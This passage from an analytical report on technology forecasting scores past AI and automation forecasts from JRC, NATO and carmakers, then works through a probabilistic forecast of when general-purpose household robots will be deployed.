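Customers or regulators can also withdraw a system that is already in use. Since January 2026, Doctronic's AI system has renewed prescriptions for chronic conditions in Utah. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the programme's immediate suspension, warning that patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the state refused because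 it considered the system safe. A different decision could have ended the deployment within four months of its start.

Smaller reversals can add up. Suppose that each year 10 percent of the hospitals without the X-ray reader adopt it. If no hospital ever drops it, more than half will be using it in the seventh year. If 5 percent of users drop it each year, use passes half in the ninth year. If 10 percent drop it each year, the share of hospitals using it approaches 50 percent but never passes it. A forecast of wide use should therefore count the hospitals using the reader on a given date, not all those that have ever adopted it.

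## How past forecasts turned out

Past forecasts can show how much to trust readiness forecasts, but few are precise enough to score. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues admitted in both of their JRC studies that people are still "terribly bad at predicting" which capabilities and products will become real, even in the short term. They included some expectations anyway, and enough time has passed to check many of them.

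Forecasts of what a system will be able to do (capability forecasts) have to be scored separately from forecasts of when people will use it (deployment forecasts). In this section, a forecast is "too optimistic" if the event came later than predicted or never happened, and "too cautious" if it came sooner.

### Scoring the JRC's expectations

The table lists twelve expectations from the two studies that give some indication of timing.

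| Expectation | Edition | Kind | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying robots that touch what they inspect go from TRL 7 to TRL 9 in three to five years | 2022 | Deployment | Companies were selling drones with ultrasonic contact probes by 2024 | Right, or slightly too cautious |
| Germany issues its first permits for driverless systems in 2022 | 2022 | Deployment | The regulator approved a driverless parking system at Stuttgart airport in November 2022 | Right |
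| Honda has a car that needs no driver in set conditions by 2026 | 2020 | Deployment | Honda's partner, General Motors, gave up driverless taxis in December 2024 | Probably too optimistic |
| High-quality translation of any text remains a "utopia" in the short or medium term | Both | Capability | Language models translate almost any kind of text, and Amazon began offering AI translation of books in 2025 | Probably too cautious |
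| Larger models and data sets solve noise and accents in speech recognition in the short or medium term | Both | Capability | OpenAI released Whisper, which copes well with both, in September 2022 | Mostly right |
| Recognising emotion, tone and intention in speech is a long-term goal | Both | Capability | OpenAI released a voice assistant that responds to tone of voice in 2024 | Partly too cautious |
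| Software that learns tasks in any domain from a few examples does not reach TRL 9 soon | Both | Deployment | General models learn many tasks this way but still fail at much office work | Right so far |
| Agents that negotiate with all kinds of partners take a long time to mature | 2022 | Deployment | No agreed test exists | Open |
| Open-ended assistants may advance rapidly | Both | Deployment | ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 | Right, but undated |
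| Software that creates any kind of image or sound has a long way to go | 2022 | Deployment | DALL-E 2, an image generator, opened to everyone in September 2022 | Too cautious |
| Large models make progress on reasoning and common sense in the longer term | 2022 | Capability | OpenAI released a model trained to reason step by step in September 2024 | Probably too cautious |
| Recognising people in medical masks has a long way to go | 2022 | Deployment | iPhones could recognise their masked owners from March 2022, but that is a much easier task | Open |

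Only three of the twelve expectations included a year or a number of years, and one of those was Honda's own target. The date of that target is uncertain, because Martínez-Plumed and colleagues gave it as 2026 but the web address of the Honda announcement they cited contains the year 2025.

The researchers' own two dated forecasts were both right. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a forecaster who is right only 16 percent of the time would get both right about once in 40 attempts. Both forecasts were also about events that were already close. Germany had passed the necessary law, and engineers had flown the inspection drones in real operating conditions.

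Whether the drone forecast has come true also depends on how strictly one reads the definition. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues rated contact inspection together with simple maintenance, such as cleaning or de-icing wind turbines. Companies now sell some drones for contact inspection and others for washing buildings. Someone who reads the definition as requiring one drone to do both jobs could reasonably say the forecast has not yet come true.

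#### Why the software forecasts differed

The speech forecast was good partly because the researchers considered how the obstacles of noise and accents could be overcome. They expected larger data sets and models to do this. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio, and its accuracy in difficult conditions improved much as the researchers had expected. Whisper also sometimes produces sentences that nobody spoke, so the problem is not fully solved.

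They reasoned differently about translation. They pointed out that existing systems could not interpret a text in context, choose between near-synonyms or handle humour, and concluded that high-quality translation of any text was far off. They described the systems accurately, but larger models and data sets reduced those problems too. They also expected little from software that learns tasks in any domain, partly because researchers had already worked on it for decades, but slow progress in the past is weak evidence of future progress once researchers change their method.

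Image generation was the clearest miss. The 2022 study rated software that can create any kind of picture at TRL 2 to 6 in the text, but at TRL 1 to 5 in the chart's caption. The researchers knew about the first DALL-E, which OpenAI had announced in 2021, and treated it as promising research. The public could use its successor before the end of 2022.

Four of the software expectations were too cautious, at least in part, but these errors are not independent, because better translation, image generation, voice assistants and reasoning all came from training very large models on vast amounts of data.

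#### Testing the NASA times

The NASA times can be tested in the same way. The table below adds the median time NASA's technologies needed to reach TRL 9 to the dates of five ratings or demonstrations, and compares the results with what happened. Where the JRC gave a range of levels, the calculation uses the highest.

| Application | Level and year | Date from the NASA median | First use or approval |
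|---|---|---|---|
| Driving in traffic jams with a person on standby | TRL 8, 2020 | 2021 | 2021 |
| Driverless parking in a prepared car park | TRL 7, 2017 | 2021–2022 | 2022 |
| Drones for contact inspection | TRL 7, 2022 | 2026 | 2024 or earlier |
| Creating any kind of image | TRL 6, 2022 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Driverless taxis in a limited area | TRL 7, 2022 | 2026 | 2020 |

Forecasts based on the NASA times were accurate for the first two applications and reasonably accurate for drones. For image generation, the forecast was about five years too late. Even the fastest of NASA's twelve technologies took 1.3 years to get from TRL 6 to TRL 9, so the whole forecast range fell after the actual date. The error for driverless taxis instead arose because the service was already running when the researchers rated it.

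These five cases cannot show how accurate the method is in general, because all five applications were deployed. A fair test would also include applications that stalled.

### AI in NATO's technology reports

NATO's *Tech Trends Report 2017* sorted twelve technologies by when they would most disrupt military operations. Specialist panels updated their notes on new technologies, and staff grouped the notes and assigned each group to a period with the panels' advice. They expected artificial intelligence to take more than 20 years to have this effect.

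Less than three years later, Reding and Eaton wrote in *Science & Technology Trends 2020-2040* (2020) that AI was already disrupting military capabilities or would have a significant effect within five to ten years.

| Technology | 2017 report | 2020 report |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | More than 20 years | Under way, or within 5 to 10 years |
| Data analysis | Less than 6 years | Under way, or within 5 to 10 years |
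| Uncrewed aircraft (2017), autonomy (2020) | Less than 6 years | Under way, or within 5 to 10 years |
| Hypersonic weapons and vehicles | More than 20 years | Under way, or within 5 to 10 years |
| New materials | 6 to 20 years | 10 to 20 years |

NATO's experts appear to have brought their forecast for AI forward from after 2037 to before 2030, but some of that change comes from the wording. In 2017 NATO defined AI as machines' ability to match humans at learning, reasoning, planning and acting in complex environments. It listed analysis of large amounts of data separately, as "predictive analytics", and expected that to have its greatest effect within six years. Much of what people now call military AI would have counted as predictive analytics.

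The forecast event also changed. The 2017 dates refer to peak disruption, while the 2020 dates refer to significant disruption, which comes earlier and can precede the peak by decades.

Under the 2017 definition, the AI forecast is hard to prove right or wrong before 2037. American officers said in 2024 that AI had helped them choose targets for air strikes, but picking out objects in images is far from matching humans at planning and acting. Also, nobody can identify a peak until it has passed. The 2020 forecast is easier to support because armed forces now use AI, but "significant" is so vague that almost any use would satisfy it.

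The forecast for uncrewed aircraft was more accurate. NATO's experts expected the greatest disruption by 2023, and by then small drones had become central to the war in Ukraine. But armed forces were already flying drones routinely in 2017, as NATO acknowledged, so the experts were mainly predicting wider use.

The forecast for hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, changed between the reports in the same way as the forecast for AI. Russia declared its Avangard glide vehicle operational in December 2019. This first deployment came only two years after NATO's experts had forecast that the greatest effect of this physical technology was more than 20 years away.

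NATO also warned that a discovery could shorten a predicted 20 years to two, or an unexpected difficulty could lengthen two years to 20. The warning is sensible, but a forecast with so wide a margin is little help in choosing between projects. Reding and Eaton mention some evidence that studies like theirs have anticipated developments within broad periods. They add that the technologies within a group may develop very differently from the group as a whole, and giving "machine translation" a single readiness level has the same problem.

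### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a good test of readiness forecasting because they had a detailed scale of automation, large budgets and many public promises. SAE International, a vehicle industry standards body, defines six levels of driving automation, which Martínez-Plumed and colleagues used as generality levels in both editions.

| SAE level | Who drives | TRL in 2020 | TRL in 2022 |
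|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver does everything | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | The car helps with steering or speed, but not both | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | The car controls steering and speed while the driver supervises | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | The car drives, but a person must take over when asked | 8 | 5–9 |
| 4 | The car drives itself in set conditions and needs no one to take over | 5–7 | 4–7 |
| 5 | The car drives itself wherever a typical driver could | 1–3 | 2–4 |

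#### A scale that does not nest

The SAE levels describe how much the human has to do. Developers separately specify the situations the car can handle, called its "operational design domain". These situations are defined by conditions including the type of road, the speed, the light and the weather.

One car can be at different SAE levels in different conditions. In an example from Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, a lane-keeping system is at level 4 on a well-lit motorway, level 3 at night and level 2 in rain or snow. A level 4 system that parks cars in one garage covers far fewer situations than a level 2 system that works on most motorways. So a higher SAE level does not always include everything a lower one covers, as a higher level of generality should.

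In 2020 the researchers noted that someone could build a scale from simple trips to complex ones, but they kept the SAE levels because most discussions use them.

The 2020 edition cited Waymo's driverless cars in Arizona and Nuro's small delivery vehicles as early evidence for level 5 driving automation. The 2022 edition counted both companies' vehicles under level 4, which was correct because the cars worked only in limited areas.

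Companies did not reach the levels of driving automation in order either. Waymo opened its driverless taxi service, a level 4 system, to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. A month later, Japan approved Honda's traffic jam system, the first level 3 system cleared for sale there. A forecaster who waited for level 3 before expecting level 4 would have failed to predict the first driverless taxis.

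#### A rating that was too low

Waymo's service should also have raised the 2022 rating for level 4, because the JRC's charts are meant to show the most advanced system. Waymo was already carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in part of Phoenix, which is TRL 9 for a taxi service limited to that area.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues called the service one of the greatest achievements in autonomous driving so far. Yet they rated level 4 at TRL 4 to 7, most commonly TRL 5, and stated that no commercial level 4 system existed because no country had the laws to support one. But Arizona had allowed driverless cars on its roads since 2018. The researchers seem to have rated the typical project instead of the leading one.

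They also named Uber alongside Waymo as a company with taxis open to the public, although Uber had agreed in December 2020 to sell its self-driving division.

#### Promises and withdrawals

Companies made the opposite error, predicting self-driving cars too early. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues cited announcements that everyone would be a "permanent backseat driver" by 2020, along with several manufacturers' targets. The table adds a well-known promise by Tesla.

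| Company | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Audi | A level 3 car in 2018 | Gave up the system in April 2020 |
| General Motors (Cruise) | Driverless taxis in 2019 | Began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022 and closed the service after an accident |
| Toyota | Self-driving cars by 2020 | Began selling a motorway system in 2021 that the driver must supervise |
| Honda | Highly automated motorway driving by 2020 | Leased out 100 cars in 2021 that could drive themselves in slow traffic |
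| Tesla | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Started a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

Audi's system was probably the closest to being ready. It was designed for traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour, and the JRC researchers put such systems at TRL 8. But there was no clear legal route to market, and Audi dropped the system the same year a United Nations body adopted rules for this kind of car. If Audi's forecasters had treated the law as a separate step, they could have seen that better engineering would not bring the date forward.

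Cruise was serving customers when one of its cars struck a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. Another car had knocked her down, and the Cruise car dragged her several metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. Ford and Volkswagen had already closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues had warned that releasing a technology too early can turn the public against it.

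#### Driverless taxis in use

Waymo expanded slowly at first. It opened in Phoenix in 2020 but did not let everyone in San Francisco book a ride until June 2024. Growth then sped up, with paid rides rising from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 250,000 in April 2025. In February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas.

Driverless taxis were well past first deployment but still far from wide use. In 2025, Uber handled more than 30 million trips and deliveries a day worldwide. Waymo's 400,000 rides a week come to about 57,000 a day, or roughly one for every 500 Uber trips and deliveries.

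Each new city requires a more general system because its streets, weather and driving habits are different. The pace of growth in rides therefore reflects partly a deployment lag and partly further development, so the time between Phoenix and San Francisco is not a good estimate of how long an unchanged product takes to spread.

#### Which step failed

The main error in forecasts of "self-driving cars by 2020" was that they left the term ambiguous. It could mean a taxi that operates in one suburb or a car that anyone can buy and send anywhere. Waymo offered the first in 2020, but no company was close to offering the second.

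With the narrower definition, the usual method would have worked well. In October 2015, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, drove a blind man through Austin in a car with no driver and no steering wheel. If that ride counts as TRL 6, the NASA median of 5.4 years gives a deployment date in early 2021. If it counts as TRL 7, because the car used public roads, the median of 4.4 years gives early 2020. The service opened to the public in October 2020, between the two dates.

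This is one example, chosen with hindsight, and the NASA range would have allowed any date from 2016 to the mid-2030s. It still suggests that the larger error came before the conversion into dates, when forecasters treated a demonstration on selected streets as evidence about cars that could go anywhere.

The other steps failed in particular cases. The JRC rated level 4 too low in 2022, Audi set its date without accounting for the missing legislation, and Cruise made little allowance in its plans for the consequences of an accident. Correcting for regulation alone would have fixed only Audi's forecast.

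### The hype cycle

Self-driving cars also seem to follow the "hype cycle", a pattern described by the research company Gartner. Expectations for a new technology climb to a peak, collapse when it disappoints, and then recover as people learn what it is good for. Gartner's yearly charts show where each technology stands in the cycle and roughly how many years it needs to reach the final plateau.

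In hindsight, the history of self-driving cars easily fits a pattern of enthusiasm, collapse and recovery. Enthusiasm was high around 2015, several companies gave up between 2020 and 2024, and driverless taxis then grew quickly. But many technologies have good and bad years, and an analyst who knows the outcome can choose which disappointment to call the collapse. In 2020, an analyst could not have known whether self-driving cars would recover or disappear.

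Martínez-Plumed and colleagues connect the hype cycle with "hyper-adoption", the idea that people now take up technologies faster than they used to. They note that electricity took 70 years to reach mass adoption and the internet 20. Those figures measure the deployment lag, though, and depend heavily on when one starts counting. They do not show whether expectations rise and fall in a regular pattern.

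A fair test of the hype cycle would follow every technology on an old chart, including those that Gartner later dropped, and define beforehand what counts as reaching the plateau. It would then measure what share of the technologies labelled "five to ten years" reached the plateau between five and ten years later. Without such figures, a forecaster can't use the hype cycle as a source of dates, but can use it as a reminder that excitement and disappointment are both poor evidence of readiness.

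### Physical systems and software

A common rule of thumb is that forecasts are too optimistic for physical, safety-critical systems and too cautious for software. The cases above seem to fit. Six dated promises about cars were too optimistic, counting Honda's target for 2026, and four of the JRC's expectations for software were too cautious. If the ten errors were independent and unrelated to the kind of technology, the chance of all six optimistic ones being about cars and all four cautious ones being about software would be 1 in 210.

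However, the two groups also differ in who made the forecasts. Car companies, which had investors and customers to impress, made the promises about cars, while researchers with nothing to sell made the forecasts about software.

| Forecaster | Physical systems | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Too optimistic about self-driving cars | No cases |
| Outside researchers | Right about inspection drones and German permits, too low in rating driverless taxis | Too cautious in four cases, right or mostly right in three |

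The outside researchers were right or too cautious about both software and cars, including taxis, where a failure could kill someone. The optimism about cars may therefore have come from the companies rather than the kind of product. The cases include no company forecasts about software, so they can't show whether companies would have been too optimistic there as well.

The kind of product could still affect how long a delay lasts. A software company can release a new version within weeks, but a car company has to test, certify and manufacture its product first.

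The sample is too small and selective to settle the question. The software errors share a cause, and so do the promises about cars, because the companies copied one another's targets and underestimated the same rare situations on the road. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues cited the car companies' promises because they had failed, and nobody collects the modest targets that companies met on time.

A better study would have the same people give dates for both kinds of technology and would follow every forecast to the end. If 70 percent of software forecasts and 50 percent of forecasts for physical systems were too cautious, the study would need about 90 independent forecasts of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

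Until someone has such data, forecasters should consider who made a prediction as well as what kind of technology it concerns. They should allow for delay when a car company announces a launch date. Before accepting an outside expert's view that some ability of a general-purpose model is distant, they should ask whether larger models and more data would remove the obstacle.

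## A complete forecast, worked for household robots

This example forecasts when a robot will do several kinds of housework in homes it has not seen before. It gives the chance of first deployment within two, five and ten years of December 2026, which means by the end of 2028, 2031 and 2036.

### A definition that can be settled

"Household robot" could mean a vacuum cleaner or a mechanical butler, so the forecast needs a definition such as this one:

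"At least 50 paying households in one country have used the same model of robot at home for three months in a row. None of the households belongs to an employee of the maker or an investor in it, and the maker collected no training data in their homes before delivery. The robot tidies rooms, makes beds, folds laundry, loads a dishwasher and wipes kitchen surfaces. It finishes at least 90 percent of the chores people ask it to do. A chore that it refuses, or that someone in the home has to redo, counts as unfinished. Remote staff control or guide the robot in at most 5 percent of chores. An auditor, a consumer organisation or a published study has confirmed these figures."

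In a household that asks for five chores a day, a robot that barely meets this standard fails at one chore every two days, and a stranger looks through its cameras about once every four days. Some customers would want better, but most would probably call it a working product.

The three months also mean that robots must be in customers' homes by the start of October 2028 to count as deployed by the end of that year. The next narrower version of the application would only fold laundry, and the next broader one would also cook and clean bathrooms.

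### From the 2022 ratings to 2026

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues rated home cleaning robots at three levels of generality. The last column is a new rating based on the evidence below.

| Generality level | What the robot does | TRL in 2022 | TRL in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One cleaning task without handling varied objects, such as vacuuming | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | One task that involves handling varied objects, such as folding laundry | 3 | 6–7 |
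| 3 | Many chores with the same robot | 1 | 5–7, most likely 6 |

In 2022, the evidence for level 2 was a few research prototypes that folded laundry or ironed clothes. Working prototypes could not quite make a bed yet. The large manufacturers were competing at level 1, for instance by adding voice assistants to vacuum cleaners. The application defined above belongs to level 3, which doesn't require the robot to look like a person.

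#### Figure's test in 30 homes

The strongest new evidence comes from Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots. In September 2026 it published a test of Helix 2.5, the AI model that controls its Figure 03 robot, in 30 rented homes around San Francisco. Figure had trained the model on each chore elsewhere but collected no data in these homes. It also tested a version that it had not first trained on Index, its large collection of recorded human activity, for comparison. Park's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean summary, gives the counts.

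| Chore | What counted as success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Folding towels | Four towels folded and in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Making a bed | Pillows and duvet in place, duvet spread flat | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

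Figure gave no credit for partial success and counted a trial as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. If the trials were independent, the true success rate in similar homes would probably be between 52 and 61 percent. The uncertainty is larger than that because each home supplied about 14 trials, and a difficult room could cause several of them to fail.

The result for toys also shows how reliable a robot must be at each step of a long chore. If the robot has the same chance of success with each of the 14 toys, a 40 percent success rate for the whole room means about 94 percent for each toy, since 0.94¹⁴ is about 0.4. A 90 percent success rate for the room would require more than 99 percent for each toy, or roughly one eighth as many mistakes.

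Figure ran the test itself, used a separate version of the model for each chore, and covered only three of the five chores in the definition. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports in its title that others in the industry think the model does not generalise at all. Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics is not solved, according to Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026).

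#### Robots with customers

Several companies already offer robots for the home, but people help run them. 1X is taking orders for its NEO robot at $20,000, or $499 a month, and has said that American deliveries will start in 2026. Salvador reports that NEO will arrive with "basic autonomy" and that owners can schedule a remote expert for unfamiliar tasks. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), a Russian magazine article, says more bluntly that NEO works under an operator in a virtual reality headset. De La Cruz (2026), in *Present-Day Developments*, reports that a woman in San Francisco who tried Tau Robotics' $30-an-hour robot housekeeper was satisfied with the cleaning, but that a person was controlling that robot remotely too.

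These services are useful evidence that the machines can physically do housework and that some people will pay for it, but much weaker evidence that a robot can do it with remote help on at most one chore in twenty. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) makes a similar point about NEO, whose hands can sense touch and control their grip but still need reliable software.

Factory work is further from the definition. An earlier Figure robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in about 1,250 hours, which shows that the hardware can work for long periods. But the robot did the same job in the same place, and BMW added safety barriers and partitions that few people would want at home.

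#### Tests by researchers

Researchers' tests of general robot models have had mixed results. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) tested several models on four household tasks, including cleaning a dish and folding shorts. The best model, π0, had a success rate of about 72 percent in familiar conditions and about 14 percentage points lower with unfamiliar objects. Two other general models succeeded about 13 percent of the time in familiar conditions.

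*VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a benchmark that other laboratories can copy cheaply, found overall success rates of 23 to 34 percent in repeated runs under changed conditions. The two models it compared folded a towel in 73 and 47 percent of attempts. Both failed every attempt at a task that required repeating an action with a pepper pot a stated number of times.

Developers report higher figures for their own new models. *SVA-WAM* (2026) reached 75 percent on a cup-placing task when the researchers changed the lighting, the background, the arrangement or the surrounding objects. The model in *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) scored 82.5 percent on longer tasks with unfamiliar objects, but that figure includes partial credit and comes from only ten runs of each task.

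New tasks are harder still. In *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), the model π0.5 succeeded every time at two familiar tasks but averaged 24 percent on tasks it had not seen. The definition avoids most of this difficulty by listing the chores in advance, which lets the maker train for them. The robot must still cope with new homes, which Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes as a bigger challenge than agility or dexterity.

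#### The current level

Figure ran its test in real homes, but the trials were prepared and involved no customers, so the test fits TRL 6. One could argue for TRL 5 because nobody has shown one robot doing all five chores in unfamiliar homes, and the least ready essential part sets the rating. TRL 7 would need a field test with ordinary households. NEO might provide one, but its remote operators make that doubtful.

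The forecaster therefore assigns probabilities of 40 percent to TRL 5, 50 percent to TRL 6 and 10 percent to TRL 7. None of the independent tests covers Helix 2.5, so the probabilities for TRL 6 and TRL 7 depend heavily on one company's account.

### Calculating the chance of first deployment

The NASA technologies took a median of 6.8 years to reach TRL 9 from TRL 5, 5.4 years from TRL 6 and 4.4 years from TRL 7. The lognormal curve fitted earlier had an 80 percent range from the median divided by 3.3 to the median multiplied by 3.3. With the same spread at every starting level, the chance that a successful technology arrives within t years is

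chance = Φ(ln(t / m) / 0.93)

where m is the median time and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The figure 0.93 is the standard deviation that corresponds to the factor of 3.3. From TRL 6, for example, the chance of arriving within five years is Φ(ln(5 / 5.4) / 0.93) = Φ(−0.08), or 47 percent.

Next, the forecaster adjusts for shared progress in general models. If general robot models keep improving rapidly, which the forecaster gives a 60 percent chance, the times are half as long as NASA's. If progress slows, they are the same as NASA's. The forecaster should use the same 60 percent figure in forecasts for warehouse robots or care robots that depend on the same advances.

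Figure's results are one reason to expect rapid progress. Learning from Index multiplied the odds of success by about 14, from 35 successes and 385 failures to 237 successes and 183 failures. Reaching 90 percent success would require another sevenfold increase in the odds. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese report on the test, adds that errors in predicting the robot's next movement fell steadily as Figure increased the data up to eightfold. But better predictions don't guarantee that the robot will finish its chores, and Figure can't repeat the jump from no Index data to a large amount. The forecast halves the times rather than cutting them further because better software doesn't shorten a three-month home trial or the time it takes to build a factory.

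The last adjustment accounts for the chance that household robots never meet the definition. Specialised machines might do the same chores more cheaply, or households might refuse to have cameras moving around their homes. The forecaster rates the difficulty of the work at the third of Mankins's five grades, which implies an 80 percent chance of success and a 20 percent chance that the application never arrives.

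| Step in the calculation | By end of 2028 | By end of 2031 | By end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From TRL 5, at NASA's pace | 9% | 37% | 66% |
| From TRL 6, at NASA's pace | 14% | 47% | 75% |
| From TRL 7, at NASA's pace | 20% | 55% | 81% |
| Weighted by the chance of each level | 13% | 44% | 72% |
| The same, with all times halved | 35% | 72% | 91% |
| 60% chance of halved times, 40% of NASA's | 26% | 61% | 83% |
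| **With a 20% chance of never arriving** | **21%** | **48%** | **66%** |

The calculation uses unrounded figures. The chance of first deployment passes 50 percent in early 2032. The last digit of each probability means little, but the forecaster should record it so someone can score the forecast later.

### The chance of wide use

If wide use means that one in ten American households has a robot that meets the same standard, it would take roughly 13 million robots. Alex Zhou, the founder of a robotics company, estimates that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). If annual installations doubled every year and every robot went to an American home, the cumulative total would pass 13 million in 2034.

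The forecaster therefore expects a lag of several years and treats 5, 7, 9, 13 and 20 years as equally likely. Wide use by the end of 2036 would then require first deployment by the end of 2031, 2029 or 2027, depending on which of the three shorter lags applies. The same method as before gives chances of 48, 32 and 7 percent. The two longer lags rule it out. The average is

(48 + 32 + 7 + 0 + 0) / 5 ≈ 18 percent

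If 30 percent of such products stall after first deployment, the chance of wide use by 2036 falls to about 12 percent. The calculation gives zero for 2028 and 2031 because the shortest lag is five years. A forecaster should record "below 1 percent", since an unexpectedly cheap robot could spread faster than that.

### Measured and judged inputs

| Input | Value | Measured or judged |
|---|---|---|
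| Current level | TRL 5 to 7 | Judged, from measured success rates |
| Median times to TRL 9 | 6.8, 5.4 and 4.4 years | Measured for twelve NASA technologies; judged to apply to robots |
| Spread of the times | Factor of 3.3 | Measured from TRL 6; judged for the other levels |
| Chance of rapid progress | 60% | Judged |
| Effect of rapid progress | Times halved | Judged |
| Chance of never arriving | 20% | Judged |
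| Deployment lag | 5 to 20 years | Judged |
| Chance of stalling after first deployment | 30% | Judged |

Only the NASA figures are measured, and even those come from a different field. The forecast is therefore best read as a set of opinions made consistent through arithmetic.

Robots that do many chores were rated TRL 1 in 2022 and reached about TRL 6 a little over four years later. In the NASA records, each of those five steps took a median of one year, so the robots have advanced at a roughly ordinary speed. This is a reason not to give rapid progress a probability much above 60 percent, although early speed did not predict later speed well in those records.

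### Which inputs matter most

To test the forecast, the forecaster changes one input at a time and keeps the others fixed. Each cell in the table shows the chance of first deployment with the less favourable value, then with the more favourable one.

| Input | Values tried | By 2028 | By 2031 | By 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to TRL 9 | Twice as long; half as long | 7–41% | 27–66% | 48–76% |
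| Chance of never arriving | 50%; 10% | 13–23% | 30–55% | 42–75% |
| Chance of rapid progress | 0%; 100% | 10–28% | 35–57% | 57–72% |
| Current level | Certainly TRL 5; certainly TRL 7 | 17–28% | 44–57% | 63–71% |

The time to TRL 9 has the largest effect on the forecasts for 2028 and 2031. For 2036, the chance of never arriving matters slightly more, because most of the robots that will ever succeed will have done so by then. The current readiness level matters least for 2031 and 2036, and for 2028 it matters about as little as the chance of never arriving. The forecaster would learn more from finding out how long comparable robots took to reach the market than from debating whether Figure's test counts as TRL 5 or TRL 6.

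The ranking depends on the values tried, which are judgments. Doubling or halving the times is reasonable because the median time from TRL 6 was uncertain by about a factor of two.

Changing the definition could affect the forecast more than changing any of these inputs. If the definition allowed unlimited remote help, the chance by 2028 would be much higher than 21 percent, since the robot housekeeper in San Francisco already did a satisfactory job with remote help. Requiring 99 percent success instead of 90 would push the dates back, perhaps by years.

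### Comparison with published forecasts

Company forecasts sound much more optimistic. Elon Musk said in October 2026 that Tesla could ship its Optimus robot to customers in 2027 (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). 1X plans to expand deliveries beyond the United States starting in 2027.

Most of the gap comes from how the forecast defines the event. A company can ship thousands of robots even if none of them meets that definition. Zhou thinks only a few thousand humanoids are doing work and that customers bought most of the others for entertainment. Tesla and 1X could both meet their schedules without changing the 21 percent forecast for 2028.

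Incentives may explain some of the rest, as with promises about self-driving cars. Tesla missed its robotaxi target, so its dates deserve caution, but that doesn't mean every robot will be as late.

Investors also appear optimistic. Nexithon Technologies reports that Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids for workplaces, went public at a valuation of $2.5 billion after earning $174,362 in the first half of 2026. That valuation implies a great deal of growth but not when it will happen, and all of it could come from warehouses.

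The 2022 JRC study is closer to an independent expert forecast. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues expected that robots would need to get better at handling objects in single tasks before general robots could make significant progress. They gave no dates, so their view isn't directly comparable with 21, 48 and 66 percent. The order they expected now looks doubtful, because Figure's results for three chores came from the same basic model at the same time.

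### Scoring the forecast with the Brier score

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25.

Suppose the first deployment happens in 2030. The forecast for 2028 then scores (0.21 − 0)² = 0.044, the one for 2031 scores (0.48 − 1)² = 0.270, and the one for 2036 scores (0.66 − 1)² = 0.116. The average is 0.143.

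An optimist who gave probabilities of 90, 95 and 99 percent would score 0.271, almost all of it from the 2028 forecast. A sceptic who gave 2, 10 and 30 percent would score 0.433. If no robot met the definition by the end of 2036, the sceptic would score best, with 0.033 against 0.237 for the main forecast.

The three probabilities concern the same event, so one lucky or unlucky date affects them all, and their average is weak evidence of the forecaster's skill. A fair assessment would need dozens of forecasts for different applications, preferably ones that don't all depend on progress in the same robot models.

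### When to change the forecast

The forecaster should decide in advance which events would change the probabilities. These should raise them:

- An independent group repeats Figure's test in other homes and finds a success rate of at least 80 percent.
- One robot does all five chores in unfamiliar homes without anyone changing its software between chores.
- A company publishes audited figures showing that remote staff help with fewer than one chore in ten.
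- Most customers keep paying the monthly fee after the first year.

These should lower them:

- Success rates in unfamiliar homes stay near 56 percent although developers use much more data.
- Remote operators still do most of the work a year after the first deliveries.
- A robot seriously injures someone and the maker withdraws it.
- The leading companies give up on homes to concentrate on factories.

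Some news should hardly change the forecast. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) describes how Figure disposed of old robots by having them jump into a furnace of molten steel. The stunt was impressive but isn't evidence about whether robots can fold laundry. Funding announcements are weak evidence too. Figure's large new supply of computing power will only start to arrive in the second half of 2027, so the forecaster should wait to see what the company does with it.

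The size of a change can be calculated. Suppose the forecaster thinks that an independent test in 2027 has a 70 percent chance of finding a success rate of at least 80 percent if progress is rapid, but only a 20 percent chance if it is slow. If the test does find that, the chance of rapid progress rises from 60 percent to

(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 84 percent

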